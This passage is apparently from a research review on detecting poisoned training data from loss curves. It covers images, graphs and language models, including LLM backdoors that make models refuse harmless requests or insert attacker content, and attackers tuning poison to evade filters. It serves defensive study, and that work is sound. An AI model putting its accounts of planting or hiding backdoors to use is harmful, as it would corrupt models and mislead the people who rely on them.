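| Film reviews | Misspelled word at the end | 3% | 50 | 36 | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions in six classes | "Do" at the start | 1% | 100 | 75 | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age from a photograph | White square | 1% | 80 | 47 | 100% | 0.04% |

In the age task, about 41 of the 4,113 training photographs had a white square added and their recorded age changed to 50. Telltale found all of them and wrongly flagged one or two clean photographs.

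All five triggers are simple additions to the input, and all five backdoors are universal. The tests do not include harder text triggers such as the word substitutions that SEEP often missed.

The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% across all evaluations. But the detection rate was lower than that on the spoken digits and the questions, and the false positive rate was higher on the ImageNet test.

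### ASSET and Confusion Training

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two methods that need trusted data. Confusion Training makes a network forget its clean data while keeping the backdoor. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 clean examples that need no labels.

ASSET trains a detector by alternating two steps. The first makes the detector's raw scores for the trusted examples as equal as possible across classes. The second raises the loss on the suspect data. Clean examples in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. The detector then scores the classes about equally on these examples, which gives a loss near $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ when there are ten classes. Only the second step affects the poison, so the poison's loss rises further.

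This works poorly if the suspect data contains little poison, because the second step then acts almost entirely on clean examples. ASSET therefore trains a small additional network to pick out the most suspicious examples in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. To choose a threshold, it sets aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the remaining losses, and flags every example whose loss is very unlikely under that curve.

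The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for all three methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each cell lists the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

| Attack | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Partial backdoor, 2% poisoned | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |

Telltale's detection rate for Narcissus is 95.52% here but 96.00% elsewhere in the paper and in the conference slides, although the settings are the same. With 25 poisoned images, a single run can give 92% or 96% but nothing between, so 95.52% could be an average over several runs. The patch result of 99.90% also looks like an average, since 99.90% of 500 images is 499.5. The paper does not mention repeated runs.

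On Narcissus, Pan and colleagues reported a detection rate of 92.0% for ASSET and zero for Confusion Training. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *RPP*, with 92.1% for ASSET and 22.1% for Confusion Training, and false positive rates of 4.3% and 17.5% respectively. Pan and colleagues explain that the Narcissus trigger is closely entangled with the natural features of the target class, so Confusion Training erases what the network has learned about both.

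Gao and colleagues do not explain why ASSET failed on the partial backdoor. Cover images cannot account for most of its false positives, because ASSET wrongly flagged about 18,000 images and the dataset contained only 2,000 cover images. Its false positive rate was almost the same on a dataset with no poison, so it may have found little sign of the backdoor.

On the partial backdoor, Telltale outperformed Confusion Training mainly by flagging fewer clean images. Both methods found nearly all the poisoned images, but about 82% of the images Telltale flagged were poisoned, compared with 46% for Confusion Training.

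### Comparison with BaDLoss

BaDLoss finishes its detection run on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, long before Telltale begins to use the losses. BaDLoss ranks examples by their raw loss curves and removes a fixed 40% of the data. Telltale doesn't remove a fixed share, and in most tests it discards less than 1% of the clean data.

The BaDLoss tests were harder in one respect, because they combined up to seven attacks, while Gao and colleagues tested one at a time. DBSCAN could in principle find a separate cluster for each attack, but clusters of poison from different attacks might lie close enough to the clean data to merge with it. The published tests do not show which happens.

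Unlike Alex and colleagues, Gao and colleagues do not report attack success rates after filtering, so the effect of the remaining poison is uncertain. Pan and colleagues found that the patch and blended attacks succeeded over 30% of the time when more than 30 poisoned images remained. Telltale did well on both attacks by that standard, missing about one image or fewer in each of the main tests. For Narcissus, it missed one of 25. When ASSET missed two of 25, Pan and colleagues retrained the model and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 9.7%.

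### Costs and settings

Telltale needs a full training run plus more epochs after the network has converged. For Narcissus, this meant 400 epochs with four images per batch, or five million updates. Telltale used only the last 23 epochs. A data curator would not know in advance how long to train before an unknown attack shows up in the losses.

Clustering can also require a lot of computation. Comparing all pairs directly requires calculating about 1.25 billion distances for 50,000 images, and 720 billion for the 1.2 million images in ImageNet-1k.

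Gao and colleagues say they took both clustering settings from the paper that introduced DBSCAN. But whether a radius of 5 is suitable depends on the scale of the features. If every feature were twice as large, the radius would have to double to give the same clusters. The same settings worked across many datasets, which suggests that the encoder puts its codes on a similar scale each time. Gao and colleagues do not report how detection changes with the radius, and a defender without known poison has no direct way to tune it.

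### Reproduction and later tests

A committee at the conference that published Telltale checked its code and certified it as available, functional and reproduced. The code covers one experiment, the partial backdoor with ResNet-18, and comes with processed data. Running it tests the steps from the late curves to the clusters, but not the other attacks or the training run that produced the curves. The instructions give the poisoning rate as 1%, while the paper gives 2% for the same result.

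Later studies have tested Telltale's competitors more than Telltale itself. Lin and colleagues found that ASSET does badly when some classes are much larger than others. On handwritten digits with a patch trigger, ASSET detected 97.5% of the poison but also flagged 53.1% of the clean images when the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. At a ratio of 100, it detected only 33.3% of the poison and flagged 52.7% of the clean images. Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on traffic signs at a ratio of 9, but not at ratios near 100. Telltale detected 99.15% of the poison and flagged 0.18% of the clean images.

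*Checkerboard* raises a more serious doubt about training records in general. Its attack on CIFAR-10 poisons only 20 images, leaves their labels correct, and succeeds 95.72% of the time. During Anti-Backdoor Learning, these images had losses similar to or higher than those of clean images. The paper's main comparison of seven defences omits Telltale but includes PoisonSpot, a 2025 method that tracks how each example's gradients change during training and compares them with those of trusted data. PoisonSpot found one of the 20 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 73.84% of the clean ones, because the clean images differed so much from one another. Telltale might do better, since it uses late losses and needs only a few similar examples to form a cluster. But if the poisoned images' late losses vary in the same way as those of clean images, no features computed from those losses will separate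 them.

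## Do the methods work for language models, code and graphs?

The methods only partly work. On graphs, losses early in training can separate attacked nodes from clean ones. For language models that write free text, two studies ranked examples by their loss, but neither used whole loss curves. Poisoned examples tended to have high losses in one study and low losses in the other. On code, Lee and colleagues found that forgetting counts hardly varied because training was so short.

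### When a model sees each example only a few times

Telltale's text and audio tests ran for 50 to 150 epochs. Large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once, and fine-tuning often stops after a few epochs, as in SEEP's three-epoch experiments. After one epoch, an example has one recorded loss, no forgetting events and a variability of zero.

Those single losses are also hard to compare. If the training program logs an example's loss when it comes up in a batch, the losses for the first batch are computed with an untrained model and those for the last batch with a nearly finished one. To get comparable curves, a defender has to pause training at several checkpoints and compute the loss of every example at each one.

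Early checkpoints are useful because the model has not yet trained on most of the examples. If the loss on one of these has already fallen sharply, the model must have learned the necessary rule from other examples. This can happen with poisoned examples that share a trigger, but also with easy clean ones.

Alex and colleagues estimate that a scoring pass takes a third as much compute as a training epoch. At that rate, scoring ten checkpoints takes as much compute as 3.3 extra epochs, which roughly doubles the total for a three-epoch run and more than quadruples it for a one-epoch run. For pretraining, a defender would probably have enough compute to score only a sample of the data.

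Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to score in full. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example to compute and analyse gradients in a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 50,000 examples take 17 to 42 minutes per checkpoint, or three to seven hours for ten checkpoints. Computing only the loss should be faster.

The timing of the checkpoints matters too. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), a model learned a backdoor by about step 250, the end of the first epoch. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, only two came before that point.

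A model can also lose a backdoor it has learned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. A defender who scored the data only with the final model might then see little sign of the poison, even though the same examples could still install a backdoor in a model that trained on them last.

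### How an average over tokens hides a poison

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss on an answer of $T$ tokens is usually the average

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the instruction and $y_{i,t}$ is the answer's token number $t$. Suppose 5 tokens of a 200-token answer carry the attacker's content and have a loss of 4, while the other 195 have a loss of 1. The average is 1.075, compared with 1 for an answer without the attacker's content. Ordinary answers can easily differ by more than that. In a 20-token answer, the same five tokens would raise the average to 1.75.

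The average also hides how the model learns the poison. If the loss on the five tokens falls from 4 to 0, the average drops by only 0.1. If the loss on the other 195 falls from 1 to 0.8, the average drops by a further 0.195, so most of the change in the curve comes from harmless text.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) show that long answers also dilute the attack. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned answers mention something the attacker wants to insert, such as a country or a year. The model learns to insert it, without a trigger, whenever it does a certain task, such as writing a poem from a title.

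With one mention per poisoned answer, the average attack success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers. An attacker can partly avoid this drop without adding more suspicious tokens. When Sun and colleagues put the mention in the first fifth of the long answers, the success rate for years rose from 13.2% to 45.6%.

Filters based on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, have the same weakness. They usually treat high values as suspicious, but in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), poisoned answers had a lower average perplexity (7.8) than harmless ones (14.1). In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), where the attack poisons written-out reasoning, a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also flagged 18% of the clean ones.

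A defender could keep a separate loss curve for every token. For 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each and ten checkpoints, that means storing 20 million numbers, or 80 MB. The harder problem is that clean text also contains tokens with high loss. If 1% of clean tokens have a loss above 4, and they occur independently, about 87% of clean 200-token answers contain at least one.

Looking for clusters of surprising tokens helps, but names, numbers and web addresses also produce them. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) tested a detector that averages token perplexity over a sliding window. The detector was 86.8% accurate on poisoned content inserted at random positions, with a false positive rate of about 10%, but it found far less of the content when the attacker wrapped it in additional text.

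Curves over several checkpoints might do better, because the loss on planted content should fall as it is repeated in training, while the loss on a name that occurs once should stay high. But the attacker can vary the wording. In one *PoisonForge* setting, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years. The models learned to insert years in general and produced 39 different ones on average, most of which were not in the poisoned examples. There seems to be no published test of token-level loss curves as a filter for poison.

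### Tests on instruction-tuning data

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers. Two studies ranked such examples by loss and treated the highest losses as suspicious.

The earlier paper is *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Wan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs on data with 100 dirty-label poisons. Discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss then removed half of the poisons. They warn that the result depends heavily on the checkpoint, because all examples have high losses early in training and even the poisoned ones have low losses later.

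In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues found the opposite of the assumption behind the filter. They poisoned data that improves a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use it. After two epochs, they compared the losses of the poisoned examples and an equal number of clean ones.

They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 means the loss separates the two groups no better than chance, and 0 means every poisoned example has a lower loss than every clean one.

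| Task | Backdoor | Poisoning rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Unusual option labels lead to the content of option A | 5% | 0.029 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Tweets about AI count as negative | 10% | 0.000 |
| Open questions | Harmless questions about self-harm prevention or drug safety lead to a refusal | 2% | 0.000 |

A filter that removed low-loss examples would therefore have worked very well, and Wu, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the direction may help. The poison was probably easier to learn than the real task. After training on the poisoned data, one of their models classified only 74% of tweets correctly, but the backdoor worked on 99.67% of triggered ones. On the open questions, the poisoned examples may also have had low losses because refusals tend to follow a formula. Refusals may therefore have low losses even without a backdoor, so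 a low-loss filter might also discard legitimate ones.

A defender can't know in advance whether to flag examples with high losses or low ones. The studies by Wan and by Wu and Hong both measured losses after two epochs, but poisoned examples had high losses in one study and low losses in the other. BaDLoss would be a natural candidate because it looks for deviations in both directions, but neither study tests it.

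Some attacks may be harder to separate in either direction. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group or topic. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68% of such requests. The training data also includes the same requests about other groups with normal answers, which work like the cover examples of a partial backdoor because the model has to learn which group to refuse. It also includes genuine refusals of dangerous requests, so the wording of a refusal does not show that an example is poisoned.

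*PoisonForge* does not test any filter, but its results suggest a further difficulty, because the same poison can work under one training method and fail under another. The average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It was 4.7% when the researchers trained all the weights. A defender should therefore record losses under the training method planned for the final model.

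Two recent defences do not use training curves. Before fine-tuning begins, GradSentry measures how evenly each example's gradient spreads over different directions. With 10% of the data poisoned, it found all the poisoned examples in 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks. On one of these datasets, its F1 scores imply that it also flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. All four attacks added the same sentence with a malicious link to the answers, so the tests do not cover subtler content.

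*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) checks a finished model for the kind of poisoning in *PoisonForge*. It finds the tasks on which the model's predictions differ most from the original model's, then looks for new phrases that recur in the finished model's answers. This can reveal the attack but does not identify the poisoned training examples.

### Preference data

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common way to train on it is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is

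$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \ln\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Every pair starts with $m = 0$ and a loss of 0.69, so a defender could compare curves from a common starting point. One could even count a forgetting event whenever $m$ fell from positive to negative.

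There seems to be no published test of such curves on poisoned preference data. Wu, Hong and colleagues poisoned DPO data but reported no loss-based detection. Their attack succeeded at most 30% of the time. The models learned the poisoned preferences but only partly followed them when writing answers. A low loss on a poisoned pair would therefore show that the model had learned the preference, but not that the attack had worked.

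### Trajectories inside a trained model

Some work on multimodal models, which process images and text together, also detects poison from "trajectories", but these are not measured over training. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, which gives each suspect example to a model that has finished fine-tuning and tracks the first five tokens of the model's answer. At each token, it measures how the model divides its attention between image and text, and how much the prediction changes when one of them is removed, then compares these values with those of known clean examples.

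An earlier method, BYE, looks at how concentrated the model's attention is in each of its layers.

| Method | What the sequence runs over | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss, Telltale | Training epochs | Control of a training run |
| BYE | Layers of a trained model | The trained model |
| EVO-Detect | First five tokens of an answer | The trained model and clean references |

Against attacks that require a trigger in both the image and the text, EVO-Detect reduced the average attack success rate to 5.2%, compared with 81.3% for BYE. The method is useful to someone who has no training records, but this result isn't evidence for or against loss curves.

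### Attacked nodes in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and links, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. The attacker gives some nodes a false label and either links a few trigger nodes to them or changes their features.

In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the loss on attacked nodes falls early under both kinds of attack. The low losses then spread to nearby clean nodes of the same class, until the losses of the two groups overlap. They can spread because message passing mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. If a network averages each node with its four neighbours, and one of them is attacked, a fifth of the average comes from the attacked node. As the network learns to assign the attacker's label to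 such features, the loss also falls on clean nodes that rightly have this label.

The best time to separate the groups is therefore after the network has learned the attacked nodes but before the effect spreads. Suppose the average losses of attacked and clean nodes in the target class are 0.9 and 1.6 at epoch 5, 0.2 and 1.2 at epoch 10, and 0.1 and 0.3 at epoch 20. The gap is widest at epoch 10. A defender does not know the two groups, so LoSplit has to find the split from the losses themselves:

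1. Train a network for a limited number of epochs and record each node's reverse cross-entropy, the loss that HARVEY also uses.
2. Identify the attacker's label. Nodes of one class usually have similar losses, but those of the target class split into smaller groups.
3. Normalise the losses within each epoch and choose the epoch with the clearest split.
4. Separate attacked from clean nodes with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits overlapping bell curves to the losses.
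5. Give the suspected nodes random labels and raise the loss on the attacker's label, while training normally on the rest.

Reverse cross-entropy, $C(1-p)$, can widen the gap if the network also trains on it. Its gradient on the raw score for the given label has size $Cp(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for ordinary cross-entropy. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the ordinary gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5, while the reverse one grows from $0.09C$ to $0.25C$. The reverse loss therefore gives larger gradients to nodes that the network has begun to learn than to those it has not. Zhao and Wressnegger found that this loss also helped DBD, an older image defence, to isolate poisoned images.

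Jin and colleagues report that LoSplit greatly reduced attack success, kept accuracy high and outperformed RIGBD, the leading earlier defence. Removing the reverse loss, the choice of epoch or the final unlearning step made it much weaker. On clean graphs, its false positive rate was almost zero, so, unlike SEEP, it does not have to discard data when there is no attack.

The attacks included SPEAR, which changes only node features. This makes it an important test of RIGBD, which looks for nodes whose classification changes when it removes links. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that SPEAR succeeded more than 60% of the time against RIGBD, while attacks that add trigger nodes succeeded less than 15% of the time.

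Low loss alone may not be enough to isolate poisoned data in graphs. *MADE* (2024) found that standard training-time methods did this poorly, which supports LoSplit's more careful choice of epoch. But there is little independent evidence for LoSplit. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare their own defence with four others, including RIGBD but not LoSplit. They attacked only 10 nodes in the smallest of their four graphs and 565 in another. With only 10, LoSplit's mixture model would have very few points for estimating the poisoned group.

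## How many clean examples are lost, and can an attacker blend in?

Telltale usually discards less than 1% of clean examples, while BaDLoss discards about a third. An attacker who knows about either method could probably make poisoned examples harder to detect, but there are few published tests of attacks aimed at training statistics.

### From error rates to flagged examples

A filter's precision depends both on the filter and on how common the poison is. Writing precision as odds separates the two. For a poisoning rate $\pi$, a detection rate $D$ and a false positive rate $F$,

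$$\frac{\text{poisoned examples flagged}}{\text{clean examples flagged}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{D}{F}.$$

The first factor on the right describes the dataset and the second describes the filter.

Gao and colleagues report that Telltale detected 99.90% of the poisoned images in the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, so $D/F$ is about 588. With 1% of the images poisoned, there are 99 clean images for every poisoned one. The flagged images therefore include about six poisoned images for every clean one (588/99), which is a precision of 86%.

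For Narcissus, $D/F$ is 157 (96% divided by 0.61%), but there is one poisoned image for every 1,999 clean ones. Telltale therefore flags 24 poisoned and about 305 clean images, a precision of 7%. The rarity of the poison explains most of this drop. If Telltale had separated Narcissus images from clean ones as well as it did for the patch attack, its precision would still have been 23%. To reach 50% precision, a filter that caught 24 of the 25 poisoned images could flag no more than 24 of the 49,975 clean ones.

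BaDLoss separates poisoned from clean images much less sharply. Alex and colleagues poisoned about 10% of the images in GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, or about 100 in every 1,000. BaDLoss removes 400 of every 1,000 images and catches 95.1% of the poisoned ones, so about 95 of the removed images are poisoned and 305 are clean.

| Test | Poisoned to clean, before filtering | $D/F$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
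| Telltale, patch, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 99 | 588 | 86% |
| Telltale, Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 1,999 | 157 | 7% |
| BaDLoss, all attacks, GTSRB | 1 to 9 | 2.8 | 24% |

BaDLoss has higher precision here than Telltale has on Narcissus, but only because the poison is 200 times as common. Alex and colleagues also tested BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 with Narcissus as the only attack. BaDLoss removed about 20,000 images, of which at most 25 were poisoned, so its precision was no higher than 0.13%. It still cut the attack success rate from 75.6% to 0.7%.

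The harm to the final model depends more on how much clean data the filter removes than on the filter's precision. Telltale's 305 false positives on Narcissus are a tiny part of CIFAR-10, even though they outnumber the poisoned images by more than ten to one. In the single-attack tests of BaDLoss on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. Alex and colleagues suggest removing less data when the expected poisoning rate is low, but a defender rarely knows what rate to expect.

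### Small classes and difficult examples

BaDLoss discards a larger share of the clean examples in small classes. Alex and colleagues compared the largest tenth of the classes in GTSRB with the smallest tenth, with all the attacks present.

| Classes | Average images per class | Clean images removed | Clean images left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 1,298 | 25.5% | about 967 |
| Smallest tenth | 140 | 52.5% | about 67 |

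Before filtering, the large classes had about nine times as many images as the small ones. Applying the removal rates to the average class sizes gives a ratio of more than 14 to 1 after filtering.

Alex and colleagues point out that overall accuracy stayed high, but that can hide damage to small classes. If the smallest classes make up 2% of the test images and accuracy on them falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. For a traffic-sign classifier, a rare sign may matter as much as a common one.

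The BaDLoss paper suggests that the more erratic loss curves of small classes may be because the network has fewer similar examples to learn from. As a possible remedy, it proposes including a fixed number of trusted examples from every class. However, 250 trusted examples spread over 43 classes is about six per class, and BaDLoss compares each example with 50 neighbours, so at least 44 would still come from other classes. The remedy would probably work better with fewer neighbours or more trusted examples.

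Telltale's low false positive rates do not rule out the same problem, because Gao and colleagues do not break down the errors by class. Its question dataset has 5,500 training examples, in classes that range from 86 to 1,250 questions. A false positive rate of 0.38% amounts to about 21 questions. If all of them came from the smallest class, that class would lose about a quarter of its data.

The clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged were disproportionately difficult ones. In the tests with image warping and an invisible pattern, the networks misclassified about 59% of these images, compared with about 6% of ordinary test images.

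Gao and colleagues liken these images to noise, but they did not check the labels, and misclassification alone does not show whether a label is wrong. Removing mislabeled images improves the dataset, while removing correctly labeled but unusual ones takes away examples that the model may need for similar inputs later.

### False alarms on unpoisoned data

Most datasets a curator checks will probably contain no poison. Gao and colleagues therefore ran three methods on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where every flagged image is a false alarm.

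| Method | False positive rate | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 37.02% | 18,510 |
| Confusion Training | 6.59% | 3,295 |
| Telltale | 1.24% | 620 |

Telltale did best, partly because of its clustering method, DBSCAN. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with methods set to find two clusters, the false positive rate on clean data rose to 51% with K-means and 43% with hierarchical clustering.

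Telltale flagged more images in the unpoisoned dataset (620) than in some poisoned ones (about 584 in the patch test and about 329 in the Narcissus test). A curator therefore cannot tell from the number of flagged images whether someone has attacked the dataset.

A curator also can't treat a few flagged examples as evidence against the person who supplied them. At a false positive rate of 1.24%, an honest contributor of 1,000 typical images would have about 12 flagged. Gao and colleagues warn that ASSET's false alarms could lead a curator to blame honest contributors, and Telltale's false alarms could do the same at this rate.

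BaDLoss cannot identify a dataset as clean. With the recommended setting, it always removes 40% of the examples, which would be about 20,000 good images on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

### Removal or human review

A curator can delete the flagged examples automatically or have people check them. Checking is practical when the filter flags few examples. At ten seconds per image, Telltale's 329 flagged images in the Narcissus test would take 55 minutes, while BaDLoss's 20,000 would take about 56 hours.

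Checking a sample of the flagged images first would often be enough. In the patch test, 86% of the flagged images were poisoned, so a random 20 of them would include about 17 with a visible patch, most with an obviously wrong label, while a sample from unpoisoned data would include none. A reviewer could tell in a few minutes whether the dataset contained this kind of attack, which they couldn't tell from the number of flagged images.

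Manual review works poorly for clean-label poison. In the study that Han and colleagues cite, professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images with true labels. If reviewers did equally badly on the 24 Narcissus images that Telltale caught, they would recognise about three and return the other 21 to the training set. Deleting all 329 flagged images is safer against this kind of attack, and losing the 305 clean ones is a small loss.

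The choice is harder for small classes, because deleting flagged examples shrinks a class that has little data, while restoring them may bring back hidden poison. A curator could delete flagged examples from large classes and replace those from small ones with new examples from a trusted source, which would avoid both problems but cost more.

A defender can also keep the flagged images but ignore their labels. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ASD, which starts with a clean pool of ten trusted images per class and gradually adds low-loss examples. The network trains on the pool with labels and on everything else without them. Clean images outside the pool can still help the network learn, so wrongly flagging one does less harm than deleting it would.

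At first, ASD also left out difficult clean images. After 90 epochs on data with a patch attack, some had losses as high as those of the poisoned images. To separate the two groups, Gao, Bai and colleagues copy the network, train the copy on the whole dataset for one epoch with the given labels, and measure how far each example's loss falls. The loss on poisoned images drops almost to zero because the copy quickly learns the trigger. The loss on difficult clean images falls much less, so ASD adds the examples with the smallest drop to the clean pool.

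This step keeps clean examples that a loss threshold would reject. But it depends on the copy learning the trigger within one epoch. If the copy learned a poisoned example slowly, the small drop in loss would make the example look clean.

### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can try to make the poison resemble clean data. If this succeeds completely, poisoned examples have the same distribution of loss curves as clean ones, so the detection rate equals the false positive rate and $D/F$ is 1. BaDLoss would still remove about 34% of such poison on GTSRB, because it removes that share of clean images, but the attacker could compensate by adding about 50% more poisoned images. Telltale would usually remove less than 1% of the poison.

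Alex and colleagues concede that an attacker could evade BaDLoss by tuning the poison so that its losses follow those of clean examples. They did not test such an attack, but they argue that it would be impractical because it would require many training runs.

The argument that blending in takes too much computation is not very convincing for small datasets. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) optimised 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10 in about six GPU-hours, using 24 partly trained networks to predict how the images would affect a new network. Their goal was to have a single test image misclassified. Matching clean losses over 30 epochs is harder, and the attacker does not know which network the defender will use. But their result shows that tuning poison against simulated training was already practical in 2020.

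The attacker may also lose effectiveness by blending in. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLPBackdoor Defense* (2022) tested this on a detector that looks for backdoors in finished text models. The detector assumes that triggered inputs have extremely low losses, so the attacker trained the model with a modified loss on those inputs,

$$\max(\ell - \phi,\; 0),$$

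which stops pushing the loss $\ell$ down once it reaches $\phi$. With $\phi = 0.5$, the detector still classified more than 80% of models correctly on every task. Higher values made detection harder, but the attack success rate also fell a lot.

This trade-off follows partly from the definition of the loss. With two classes, the model stops choosing the attacker's label once the loss on that label exceeds 0.69. A data poisoner faces a different problem, because the attacker in this test controlled the training and a poisoner controls only the data. Clean examples usually end training with low losses too, so a poisoned example can have a low final loss without standing out. But to imitate a clean curve, it has to reach that loss at a similar speed.

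A backdoor can be effective even if the model doesn't learn it quickly. When Gao and colleagues tested the Narcissus attack, the average loss on poisoned images stayed above the clean average throughout training, yet the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Complex triggers can cause a similar problem for defences that rely on the model learning the backdoor quickly. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small extra branch alongside the main network to absorb the backdoor, then remove the branch. They warn that the branch may have difficulty capturing a complex trigger in the early epochs.

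*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* offers some evidence that individual images face a trade-off between trigger strength and evading detection. In one test, the attacker varied the strength of a striped trigger to avoid a filter based on prediction scores. Many poisoned images escaped, but most of these had a weak trigger, and the filter caught most of the strongly triggered ones. Weakly triggered images may still contribute to a backdoor, so counting only the strong ones could overstate the protection.

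Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry, their gradient-based filter for language models, against an attacker who knew the statistic, the rule for choosing the threshold and the part of the model it examines. The attacker tried to give poisoned examples gradients like those of complex clean text. GradSentry caught every poisoned example on all three datasets, and the attack never succeeded after filtering. But on one dataset its F1 score was only about 72%, which implies a precision of about 57%, so more than four in ten flagged examples were clean. GradSentry computes its statistic from gradients before fine-tuning, so this test does not establish whether loss curves would be equally robust.

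Gao and colleagues tested Telltale against an attack designed to hide in a model's internal features. The attack adds cover examples and uses weaker or less complete triggers in training than at test time. They poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 and added the same number of cover images. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time without a defence.

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
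|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 65.34% | 24.61% | 0.8% |
| Confusion Training | 93.45% | 4.90% | 5% |
| Telltale | 95.33% | 1.97% | 13% |

Telltale found about 143 of the 150 poisoned images, but it also flagged about 980 clean ones. Its false positive rate was more than three times as high as in the Narcissus test. The 150 cover images could explain only a small part of this, even if Telltale flagged them all.

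The result suggests that hiding poison from feature-based filters does not necessarily hide it from Telltale. But Gao and colleagues did not test an attack designed to change the late loss curves that Telltale uses, and such an attack might do better.

### Overall training curves and individual records

A defender who looks only at the overall training curve can miss a successful attack. Huang, Geiping and colleagues showed this with MetaPoison, which slightly alters correctly labelled images so that the trained network misclassifies one chosen test image. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes.

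To study training curves, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of dogs to make networks classify a particular bird as a dog. They trained 72 networks on unpoisoned data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned, changing the random seed each time. In all three groups, the networks fitted the training data at the same rate, and validation accuracy levelled off at about 80%. They conclude that such curves cannot reveal the poisoning.

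The groups differed clearly in how they classified the chosen bird. Huang and colleagues tracked a score that is positive when the attack fails and negative when it succeeds. It rose to about 12 in the unpoisoned networks, stayed near zero with 0.5% poison and fell to about −6 with 5%. A defender would not see this difference because the bird is not in the training set and only the attacker knows which image to check.

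Their conclusion applies to averages over the whole dataset, which a small group of examples barely affects. If $a_c$ and $a_p$ are the accuracies on clean and poisoned training examples, overall accuracy is

$$(1-\pi)\,a_c + \pi\,a_p = a_c - \pi\,(a_c - a_p).$$

Suppose that early in training the network classifies 60% of the clean examples correctly and none of the poisoned ones. If 0.5% of the data is poisoned, overall accuracy is 59.7%, only 0.3 points below the accuracy on clean examples. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small, even though accuracy on the two groups differs by 60 points. With 5% poison, overall accuracy would be 3 points lower than clean accuracy, which would be easier to see.

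Overall accuracy also doesn't show which examples the network gets right. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on 1,000 examples at every epoch. If it always misclassifies the same 100 examples, there are no forgetting events. If it misclassifies an entirely different 100 at each epoch, there are 100 forgetting events from each epoch to the next.

Individual records could therefore contain a signal that the overall curves do not, but Huang and colleagues did not publish loss curves for individual poisoned images, so their experiment does not show that it exists. MetaPoison's images have true labels, small alterations and no shared trigger, so a filter has little to detect. The published tests of BaDLoss and Telltale cover only backdoors and do not show whether either method would detect this kind of attack.

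### How reliable are the published tests?

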